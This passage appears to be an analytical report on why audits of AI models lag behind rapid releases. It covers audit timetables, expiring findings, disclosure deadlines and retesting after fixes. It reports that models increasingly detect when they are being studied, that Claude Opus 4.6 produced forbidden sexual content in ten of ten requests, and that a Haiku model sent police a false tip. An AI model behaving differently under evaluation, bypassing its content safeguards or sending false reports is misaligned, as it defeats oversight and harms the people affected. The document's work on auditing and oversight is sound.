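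### The 40-record audit

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, read far fewer studies but recorded each one in detail. He picked 40 studies on a wide range of subjects that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and checked the release date of the newest model in each. The median model age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor, and only three studies had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

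The 40 records are not a random sample, and Iacono says they can't show how common this is. He coded them alone, found candidates with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced the paper in two days. Labels such as "ChatGPT" are a problem here, as in the medical study, because Iacono dated them by the release of the model family, which could make a tested model look older than it was. He also used the newest model in each study, even if most of the analysis concerned an older one, which could have the opposite effect.

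Under the comparison hypothesis, a new release should prompt researchers to run the old and new models side by side. Only three of the 40 clearly did this after finishing their original tests, which weighs against the hypothesis, at least for academic work. Specialist testers make such comparisons more often. Artificial Analysis reports how each new model does against its predecessor, and AISI retested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge GPT-6 Astra. But these tests are meant to measure changes in the new model, and would reveal a fault in the old one only if the same questions covered it.

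### Why late results seldom lead to fixes

Researchers haven't abandoned older models. The medical literature on language models grew from 52 records in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of model families named rose from 5 to 37. Records per family rose about sixfold. The count combines versions of a model into families, and many of the papers are reviews, so it is only a rough measure of testing. Still, there is little sign that a wider choice of models left each family with less study.

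Fast releases clearly make slow studies more out of date. With 73 days between versions, a preprint that appears 56 days after a model's release will usually come out before the successor. A journal article that appears after 395 days will be about five versions behind. If the developer released a version every six months, the same article would be only two behind. This can happen even if researchers pay no less attention to the older model.

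For some findings, the delay hardly matters. Iacono expects results about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, to last longer than accuracy scores. But learning about a safety fault helps the developer and its customers most while the product is on sale. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers published 87% of their own social-impact results when they released a model and 13% later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, but by then the model might already be in wide use.

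A researcher who waits a year may also be unable to repeat a test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) audited four models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek, and tried to repeat the audits a year later. Three were no longer available under the same identifier or by the same route. The exception was OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`. For the other three companies, the researchers could only compare the old model's results from the first audit with its successor's results a year later, so they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the new model or from something else that changed during the year.

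Even when the model is still on sale, a researcher with an ordinary account can't make the developer change it. The developer can add a filter in front of an old model without retraining it, but has more reason to work on the new one. It may also hesitate to alter a snapshot that customers chose because it doesn't change. If the weights are open, the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. None of the three bibliometric studies recorded whether researchers reported their findings to the developer or how the developer responded, so the evidence that late findings go unfixed comes from individual cases.

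### Claude Opus 4.6 in August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it was then the second most capable of the 155 models Epoch AI tracked, and it has since fallen to 37th of 240. By late August, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and was still selling Opus 4.6.

Anthropic forbids its models to produce sexually explicit content. *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, a secondhand account by Ray and Scott for product managers, reports that Opus 4.6 produced it in 10 of 10 requests. It says the researcher who found the problem reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards people who report faults, and got only automated replies. It also says the model received about 1.17 million API requests on a single day in August, but doesn't say who counted them.

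Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (August 24, 2026) also reports that the researcher seems to have had no real answer, and that Anthropic still offered two other older models, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, through its API. Anthropic had retired Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available, partly because many users and researchers found it compelling. An auditor therefore can't assume that a "retired" model has no users.

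Ten failures in ten tries are enough to show that the fault is common, with a true rate of at least about 69%, but not how much better the newer models are. Ray and Scott describe the newest version as patched, and Begeek places the problem in some of the older models. The newer models apparently failed less often, but measuring the difference would require separate trial counts.

This case fits the delay hypothesis better than the displacement hypothesis. Someone tested a superseded model, but the finding became public 200 days after the model's release and 130 days after its first successor. If the fault was there from the start, it also escaped public notice during the 70 days when Opus 4.6 was the newest Opus model, which a successor can't explain. The developer's response is a stronger reason for concern. If both accounts are right, someone reported the fault through the proper channel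 while Anthropic was still selling the model, and nobody at the company engaged with the report.

It is hard to know how many people use superseded models. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculates that 84% of the text processed through OpenRouter goes to models that are not state of the art. But much of that text may go to new, cheap models rather than old ones, and OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, because they can easily switch models. A company that signed a long contract for one model snapshot would not appear in OpenRouter's data.

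### When METR's reports came out

Companies decide how early an outside evaluator can start, so a report's timing may reflect access more than interest. METR publishes the date of each of its model evaluations and labels the evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". For 11 of the 15 reports, other sources give the model's release date for comparison. Most of these release dates come from Epoch AI. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of AI-written text in academic papers, gives the dates for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) gives the date for Opus 5.5, and Iacono dates GPT-5.6 to July 9.

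| Model | Company involved | Released | METR's report | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | May 13, 2024 | August 7, 2024 | 86 |
| o1-preview | Yes | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| o1 | Yes | December 17, 2024 | January 31, 2025 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | December 26, 2024 | February 12, 2025 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | January 20, 2025 | March 5, 2025 | 44 |
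| Claude 3.7 | Yes | February 24, 2025 | April 4, 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | Yes | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | No | May 28, 2025 (DeepSeek's latest R1) | June 27, 2025 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | July 9, 2026 | June 26, 2026 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 | 0 |

The median report with company involvement came out on release day, and the median report without it came out 44 days later. All three reports without company involvement cover Chinese open-weight models, and METR published them in the first half of 2025, so the difference could partly reflect the models or the period. Three of the partnership reports also came out after release, by 39 to 86 days, which is no faster than METR managed alone. A partnership lets evaluators start earlier. Since the typical interval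 between versions is 73 days, a report published after 44 days comes out before the successor but leaves only about a month for anyone to act on it.

METR published its DeepSeek-V3 report 23 days after DeepSeek released R1, so a newer model doesn't always stop an evaluator from finishing work on an older one. But METR lists no second report on the same version of any model, and nearly all its recent reports coincide with a launch. These reports describe a model in detail at launch but don't cover how it behaves a year later.

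The list also has a gap of more than seven months, from November 19, 2025 to June 26, 2026. In that time Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 as well as Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5. None of these models has its own entry. METR spent part of the period on a pilot of company-wide risk assessments, which it considers more useful than a report at each launch, so it would be wrong to call the gap neglect. METR studies what models can do on their own, so a report on Opus 4.6 would probably not have found the problem with explicit content.

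### A study that would settle the question

The three bibliometric studies all start from published papers and look back at the models those papers tested. They can't show how a new release affects scrutiny of its predecessor, because models that nobody tested don't appear in the data. A study of that effect would have to start from the models and track the scrutiny each one receives over time.

It could take every flagship model released since January 2025 that got a successor from the same company while still on sale. For each model and each week, the researchers would count the independent tests, meaning those run by people whom the developer neither employs nor pays. They would then fit a model of this form:

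log E[Y] = m + a + w + θ × log(U) + β × S

Y is the number of tests of one model in one week, with expected value E[Y]. The constant m allows some models to attract more interest than others. The term a depends on the model's age, since testing fades after any launch, and w depends on the calendar week, since the field is growing. U is the model's usage that week, and θ measures how closely testing follows usage. S is 0 before the successor appears and 1 afterwards. The quantity of interest is exp(β), the ratio of testing after the successor appears to testing before it, with everything else equal.

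An invented example shows why the adjustments matter:

| | Before the successor | After the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests per week | 40 | 10 |
| Requests per week | 100 million | 50 million |
| Tests per million requests | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Testing fell by 75%, but use also halved, so tests per request fell by 50%. Suppose tests per request fell by 30% over the same weeks for models of the same age without a successor. The successor's release would then account for a fall of about 29% (0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.71), less than half the 75% fall in the raw count.

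The researchers should report the result with and without the usage term. A successor takes customers from the older model, so the estimate without the term shows the total drop in testing, while the estimate with it shows whether scrutiny fell faster than use. People who keep using the older model have the most reason to care about the second estimate.

The method also relies on models being replaced at different ages. If every model were replaced after exactly ten weeks, researchers couldn't distinguish the successor's effect from the ordinary loss of interest at that age. The intervals between releases in Epoch AI's data range from 28 to 111 days, which is enough variation. Each model's age still rises in step with the calendar, so researchers can't separate a steady effect of ageing from a steady trend in the field, but they can detect a break when the successor arrives.

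Each test needs two dates, when the testers ran it and when they published it, because the hypotheses differ on both:

| Hypothesis | Tests of the older model, by date run | By date published |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Fall sharply when the successor appears | Fall some months later |
| Delay | No break | Many appear long after the successor |
| Comparison | Rise in the weeks after the successor | Rise soon afterwards |

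Researchers studying this question need to record whether each test examined the older model itself or used it only as a baseline. Otherwise, an increase in launch-day comparisons could hide a decline in work that looks for new faults in older models.

Testing dates are the hardest data to get. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers in *Frontier Lag* state when the testing happened, so the researchers would have to ask the testers or rely on time-stamped results. Usage data is easier to get than it looks, because a company could supply an index for each model, with its busiest week set to 100, without revealing its sales. The constant m would absorb the unknown scale. Leaderboard votes should stay out of the main count because LMArena has almost stopped showing many older models to voters, and a fall in votes would reflect that choice.

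A company may also rush out a successor because testers have just found faults in the old model. The burst of tests before the launch would then make the drop in testing afterward look larger, so the researchers should repeat the analysis without the last few weeks before each release. They should also account for rivals' launches, since testers can switch to another company's model.

To detect a 25% fall with 80% power, the study would need about 220 independent tests before the successors appeared and 165 after, in total across all the models. The tests wouldn't be independent, because one paper often tests twenty models at once. If that made the variance five times as large, the study would need about 1,100 tests before and 830 after, and adjusting for age and usage would raise both numbers. That is a lot for a few dozen flagship models, but the medical literature alone has thousands of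 papers that name a flagship model.

The same researchers could also measure how long developers take to fix reported faults in current and superseded models. They would need to compare faults of similar severity, because people may report only the worst problems in old models. This would directly test whether the silence in the Opus 4.6 case was typical. Companies with a bug bounty already have the dates of the reports and of their own replies, but they would have to agree to share them.

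Anyone can already make a rough check of whether papers about a model family decline faster after a successor appears than before, using data published by Bin Tareaf and colleagues. The data include the publication quarter and the model families detected for all 11,628 records, along with a table of release dates. The check would cover only medicine, count papers by publication date and treat every version of GPT-4 as one model, so it could reveal a large displacement effect but would probably miss one lasting only a few weeks.

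## When to audit, how to report, and when a finding expires

Developers often replace a model within weeks, so even an accurate audit can come too late to help anyone. Auditors and regulators can choose among four timetables: testing before each release, testing within a fixed period after it, testing at regular intervals, such as quarterly, or monitoring continuously, with certain events triggering a closer look.

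### The case for testing before release

Before a release, the company can still hold the model back, and no customers depend on it yet. Outsiders also have the most leverage then, because the company wants to launch and a bad result makes that harder. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so the period before release is the last chance to prevent harm.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how testing before release is supposed to work. A developer gives a government institute the model, the institute tests it and reports the results, and the developer uses the report to decide whether to launch. The piece also says, without evidence, that developers don't really care about the result and that an institute won't say anything to upset them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025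 is a partial example, since OpenAI launched it despite the doubts of its own expert testers. Testing before release therefore prevents harm only if the company has agreed beforehand which results would stop the launch.

Testing before release is also getting harder. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of 2026 warns that models increasingly detect when they are being studied. This affects tests after release too, but auditors can then compare the results with evidence from real use.

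### Greenblatt's argument against tying requirements to releases

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, argues that tying requirements to releases has large downsides. He was writing about what companies should have to disclose, but thinks the same issue arises for other safety requirements. Model launches are already rushed and complicated. If a safety task can hold up a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time even if the work is worse, and safety researchers will waste effort in the rush.

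Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use, which a release requirement comes too late to cover. A rule that applies only at release could make people think everything before release is safe, and it leaves no obvious time to examine a model that the company never sells.

He would prefer companies to publish every quarter or, if not, within a set period after each release, such as a month. The quarterly report would also cover an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than anything on sale and the company had used it internally for longer than a set time. Companies could delay disclosure by a few months to avoid revealing their plans.

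Greenblatt acknowledges that a risky model may already be in use before the report on it is due, which is the main weakness of this approach. In effect, the results for one model have to serve as evidence about the safety of the next. He considers that acceptable while progress is gradual and companies keep a margin, ideally safeguards strong enough for any model they might train in the next six months. That condition has become harder to meet. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). At that speed, a margin meant to last six months would last only about three, the same as the interval between quarterly reports.

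The right time to audit depends on where the harm would occur. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers to suicidal users, the harm starts on release day, so an audit before release is worth doing even if it is somewhat rushed. If agents misbehave inside the company, the risk depends little on the release date, so regularly scheduled audits suit it better.

| Timetable | Main advantage | Main weakness |
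|---|---|---|
| Before each release | Can stop or change a launch | Rushed; misses internal use and later updates |
| Within a month or so after release | Tests the product that people use, without holding up the launch | Users already face any fault; a successor may be close |
| On a calendar, such as quarterly | Covers internal models and company practices | A risky model can arrive just after a report |
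| Continuous, with triggers | Can detect a change within hours or days | Shows that something changed, but often not whether it matters |

Brundage and colleagues would time each audit by how fast its subject changes. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review. API behaviour and configuration can change on any day, so they need automated monitoring.

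A year between reports can be too long, even for slow-moving subjects. The International AI Safety Report began as an annual publication in January 2025, but its team had to add an interim update that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of that year.

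### METR's periodic assessments

METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each AI company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into reports on the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the pilot, and it followed this procedure:

1. METR fixed an assessment window, February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.
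2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at that time, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It made minor corrections in response, but the companies had no right of approval.

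METR published the report on May 19 (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), 64 days after the window closed. Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new flagship model in April. The report described four companies during one stated month, so those releases didn't make it wrong. METR warned that it expected the risk to grow substantially in the coming months, so readers knew not to rely on the conclusion for long.

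The procedure had gaps, which METR disclosed. Until it approved the disclosures, any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether a company that expected a bad result would have stayed in. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what counted as important, and it admits it was slow to object to redactions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

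METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. This appears to be the 11-week study of Anthropic that METR published on November 5. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, so at least one was finished after the study began. A study of the company could include each new model as it appeared, whereas an audit of a single model would have been out of date before it ended. But this exercise covered only one company, while the first covered four.

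### An eight-week audit and a six-week release cycle

Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks and an audit takes eight. Anthropic did once replace an Opus model that quickly. One team of auditors always starts on the newest model and begins the next audit as soon as it finishes the last:

| Audit begins | Model tested | Report appears | Newest model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | A (released in week 0) | Week 8 | B (week 6) |
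| Week 8 | B (week 6) | Week 16 | C (week 12) |
| Week 16 | C (week 12) | Week 24 | E (week 24) |
| Week 24 | E (week 24) | Week 32 | F (week 30) |

Every report describes a superseded model, and nobody audits model D. A second team could audit it, but each report would still appear two weeks after the successor. Hiring more people would prevent this delay only if it made each audit shorter than the release cycle. With 73 days between releases, the median for Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models, an auditor who began on release day would finish 17 days before the successor arrived.

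Auditing every release would also be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels costs $300,000 to $600,000. A company with a release every six weeks would pay about $2.6 million to $5.2 million a year to audit them all, compared with $1.2 million to $2.4 million for quarterly audits.

However, a superseded model may still be on sale. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for 27 weeks and is due to be available in the API for 70. A report published in week 8 would have reached ChatGPT users with 19 weeks of access left and API customers with 62. That report would be late for somebody choosing a new model, but not for a business that had already built its product on the old one. Auditors should therefore write for existing customers too, and say in the first lines which versions the report covers and whether people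 can still buy them.

### Shortening the delay

An auditor can save the most time by writing the tests before the model exists. If an eight-week audit includes three weeks of writing and checking questions, preparing them in advance cuts it to five weeks, one week less than the release cycle. But after the first run, the company's logs will contain every question. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' questions without consent. They also suggest adding marked data that would later show whether a model had trained on the questions. Without such a promise, an auditor can keep one fixed set of questions to compare versions and add new ones for each audit.

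After two weeks, an auditor might publish a rapid first report with the version tested, the settings, and the failure rates with their margins of error, and leave explanations for the full report. In the six-week cycle, this gives readers four weeks in which the tested model is still the newest. People may remember the first number even if the full report corrects it, so the auditor should limit the rapid report to results that people have checked by hand and give the company a few days to point out errors.

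Auditors can also apply findings to a successor if they state the conditions. In an outside review published in May, METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. The claim it reviewed covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", so it extended to older and smaller models without a separate test of each. It did not cover the slightly more capable Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had been selling for 22 days when METR published.

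A condition like "or less capable" works when the danger comes from ability, because a weaker model can be expected to do less. It doesn't work for behaviour. The model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For a finding about behaviour, reasonable conditions are that:

- the successor runs with the same instructions, filters and tools, as far as anyone outside can tell;
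- it gets a sample of the original tests, and its results stay within a margin that the auditor set beforehand;
- the report labels the finding as carried over and gives the version and dates of the original test;
- nobody carries it over a second time without a full test.

The last condition is needed because small changes can add up over several versions while each one stays within the margin. Even with that condition, findings about rare failures are hard to carry over to a successor, because 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, however thoroughly the auditor tested the old model.

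### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion list the assumptions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how people access the model. The auditor would also state beforehand what counts as a material change. After such a change, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until somebody had reviewed it. The alternative is a simple time limit, and both approaches have precedents. Companies with an information security certificate have to keep their controls working and correct weaknesses, and an aviation firm that no longer meets the requirements of its approval has to apply for an amendment.

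AI is harder to treat this way because developers update it more often and the changes may be subtle. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should reopen an audit. They also warn auditors not to overreact to every change, since customers would learn nothing from a certificate that lapsed each week.

An auditor can still set a threshold for a particular claim. For a test of how claude.ai answers people who mention suicide, the expiry statement might be: "This finding applies to the default settings between November 2 and 13, 2026. It lapses if Anthropic announces a new default model or new instructions for the site, if the rate of unsafe answers in the monthly check rises by five percentage points, or on May 13, 2027." The monthly check has to be large enough to detect a five-point rise, and the final date protects readers if the auditor stops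 checking.

Favourable and unfavourable findings need different expiry rules, though Brundage and colleagues don't distinguish between them here. Letting a finding of "no serious fault" lapse after an update gives the company a reason to invite the auditor back. But if a finding of a serious fault also lapsed, the company could clear its record by shipping any update. An unfavourable finding should therefore stay open after an update, with a note that nobody has retested the new version, until a retest shows that the fault has gone.

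These events should reopen a finding:

| Event | Why it matters | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, or an alias that points to a new version | The tested model is no longer the one in use | Rerun the main tests |
| New instructions, filters, routing, tools or effort settings | The system can change while the model stays the same | Rerun the tests that the change could affect |
| A new product, or a new group of users such as children | The original test didn't cover them | Write new tests |
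| A drift alarm | Behaviour may have changed without an announcement | Rerun the fixed set of questions |
| An incident or a cluster of complaints | The test may have missed something | Try to reproduce the failure |
| A better way to elicit abilities or defeat safeguards | A past failure to find a danger counts for less | Repeat the test with the new method |
| A mistake in the benchmark or the judging model | The result may never have been right | Rescore the saved answers |
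| Retirement of the model | Outsiders can't test it any more | Close the finding and keep the records |

The *Audit Cards* checklist asks auditors which system updates, changes of use or discoveries about similar systems would make their evaluation obsolete, and how long they expect it to stay relevant. People reading a PDF report also need a way to learn that a finding has lapsed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that lists each company's auditor and the auditor's latest conclusions. Until one exists, an auditor can keep a web page with the current status of each finding and put its address on the first page of the report.

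All of this assumes that a model's weights stay fixed between updates, as they generally do today. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers what would happen if models kept learning from their users. For example, a coding assistant that refuses risky requests might get pushback from many honest users with legitimate reasons. It could learn that pushback usually comes from honest people and gradually refuse less, without anyone attacking it or deciding to change it. Test results from the first month would then be weak evidence of its behavior in the sixth. One proposed remedy is to require a new evaluation once a model drifts past a set limit from the tested version, but no mature method exists for choosing that limit.

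### Retirement and archives

After a developer retires a model, any dispute about an old finding has to rely on what the auditor saved. An auditor who started an eight-week audit on the day Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it would retire a Claude 3 model would have finished with four days left, too few to check a surprising result.

The archive should contain the prompts, the full answers with their time stamps, the scoring code, the judge's version, the human labels and the saved launch documents. Even 50,000 answers of a thousand words each take up only about 300 megabytes. Keeping a copy with a university library or another independent body protects against loss and lets others check that nobody altered the files later. Auditors can seal the parts that would help an attacker and publish the rest.

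An archive of a model's answers lets others rescore them with a better judge, but asking new questions requires access to the model. Auditors can save the weights of an open-weight model, but the company would have to keep a copy of a closed model running for researchers. Anthropic has shown that this is possible by leaving Opus 3 available after its retirement. Auditors who know a model will soon be retired should first run a broad set of prompts on it, including some that have no use yet.

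### What a report must contain

Two existing checklists cover most of what a reader needs. VERSIO-AI, which Gringras and Salahshoor propose for academic papers, has 13 items on the model and how the researchers tested it. *Audit Cards* deals mainly with the circumstances, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and who paid them. Combined, and with the developer's reply added, they give this list:

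| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact identifier, the product, and the parts of the system left out |
| Dates | When testing began and ended, and when the report came out |
| Settings | Reasoning on or off, effort, tools, harness, prompts, and number of runs |
| Access | Ordinary or privileged account; safeguards on or off; time, staff and computing power; any requests the company refused |
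| Auditors and funding | Their expertise, how they got the job, who paid, and earlier payments from the developer |
| Limits | What the auditors assumed, what the result doesn't cover, and when it expires |
| Redactions | Who asked for them, what kind of material they cover, and whether they affect the conclusion |
| Developer's reply | The date the auditors sent the draft, the reply or its absence, and what they changed because of it |

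Gringras and Salahshoor say a journal should reject a paper that doesn't report at least three of their items: the exact version, whether the claim is about the best AI available or only about this type of model, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about two sentences. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. The checklist's separate specification has a different minimum, the version and the date of testing, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two. An auditor of a live product needs all four items, because an alias without a date doesn't identify which model was tested.

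*Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Thirteen reports gave no information on access and resources, and 17 gave none on selection and payment. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report can get full marks for review by explaining why nobody reviewed it. Most of the reports came from developers, and all 20 predate the embedded evaluators, so the scores may not describe newer reports.

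Even a report that discloses its redactions can leave readers with little to check. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from using its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the figure, including most of the evidence that METR found strongest. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A standard label beside each figure whose supporting evidence is redacted would keep readers who see only the summary from giving it the same weight as a figure with published evidence.

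The developer can spot factual errors that outsiders can't, so it should see a draft. Brundage and colleagues want the developer's objections kept in the record with the auditor's response, so that readers can judge both. A short deadline prevents the developer from using this review to delay the report, and METR's one-week deadline is a useful precedent. If the developer doesn't reply, the report should note this and include the date the auditor sent the draft.

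Corrections need the same care. METR kept both the original and updated versions of its May review online, so anyone who had quoted the review could still find the text they had used. METR directs readers to the original, which reflects Anthropic's report as METR first received it.

### Reporting a flaw to the developer

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw has to decide how long to keep it private. The established custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a deadline. Anthropic aims to publish flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days if they are serious and 45 days if they aren't, or as soon as a fix is out, though it may allow more time if the maker is making progress. Two AI security companies have also published deadlines. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* treats a maker that doesn't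 acknowledge a report within 15 days as unresponsive and sets publication at 45 days. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 90 days. OpenAI describes its approach to timelines, for flaws it finds in other people's products, as deliberately friendly to developers.

These policies concern software flaws, and Anthropic's generally doesn't apply to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic. They are still a fair standard for AI companies, because a company that gives others 30 days has little basis for calling the same deadline unreasonable for itself. The EU's Code of Practice sets a limit of 30 business days, or about six weeks.

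*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, asks what a disclosure period should look like when a flaw affects every customer of an API. With ordinary software, one reason to wait before publishing a flaw is to give customers time to install the fix. An AI company can fix its own service for everyone at once, which is an argument for a shorter deadline. But a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, and on open-weight models that nobody can patch, so publishing it can do harm long after the first company has fixed the flaw.

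Auditors can deal with this by separating the finding from the method. They can publish that a version produced forbidden content in ten of ten attempts without printing the prompts, and give those to the developer and to any other company whose models fail the same test. A workable schedule would be:

1. Send the developer the version, dates, settings, prompts, answers and failure rate on the day the auditor confirms the flaw.
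2. Expect a reply from a person within 15 days. An automatic confirmation doesn't count.
3. Publish the finding without the method after 30 days if the flaw is serious, or after 45 if it isn't, whether or not there is a fix.
4. Publish the method only after a retest shows that the fix works and other affected companies have had time to act, and withhold it altogether if it would help people cause serious harm.

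The second step would have mattered with Claude Opus 4.6, where the researcher reportedly received only automatic replies. A longer deadline can also end after the model is retired. If a developer gives 60 days' notice of a retirement, a 90-day deadline that starts the same day ends 30 days after customers lose access, too late for the warning to help them.

### Retesting after a fix

When a developer says it has fixed a flaw, the auditor should test that claim, starting with the original prompts at the original settings. If the flaw appeared in ten of ten attempts before the fix and in none of ten afterwards, the fix has clearly had an effect, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 attempts without a failure.

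Next, the auditor should try reworded prompts that the developer hasn't seen, including some in other languages. A developer in a hurry may add a filter that recognises only the wording in the report. The auditor should also try harmless requests on the same subject, because the quickest way to stop a bad answer is to refuse everything that resembles the question. If the developer stops a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice by making it refuse to discuss medicines, patients also lose access to useful information about them.

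The auditor then repeats these tests on every version still on sale and in every product that offers it, because a fix may have reached only the company's chat website or only its newest model. Four versions, each available in an app and through an API, make eight combinations. With 60 original and 60 reworded prompts for each combination, the total is 960 attempts, which software can send in an afternoon. People then need to read only the failures and a sample of the rest.

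The published result should list each combination separately as fixed, not fixed or not tested. "Fixed in the latest version" can be true while most affected customers are still using the old one. If the developer decides not to repair an older version, customers need to know this and the retirement date so they can switch models or add their own filter. If the developer retires the version instead, the finding should stay in the archive as unfixed, because the successor may have inherited the flaw and somebody will need the old prompts to check.
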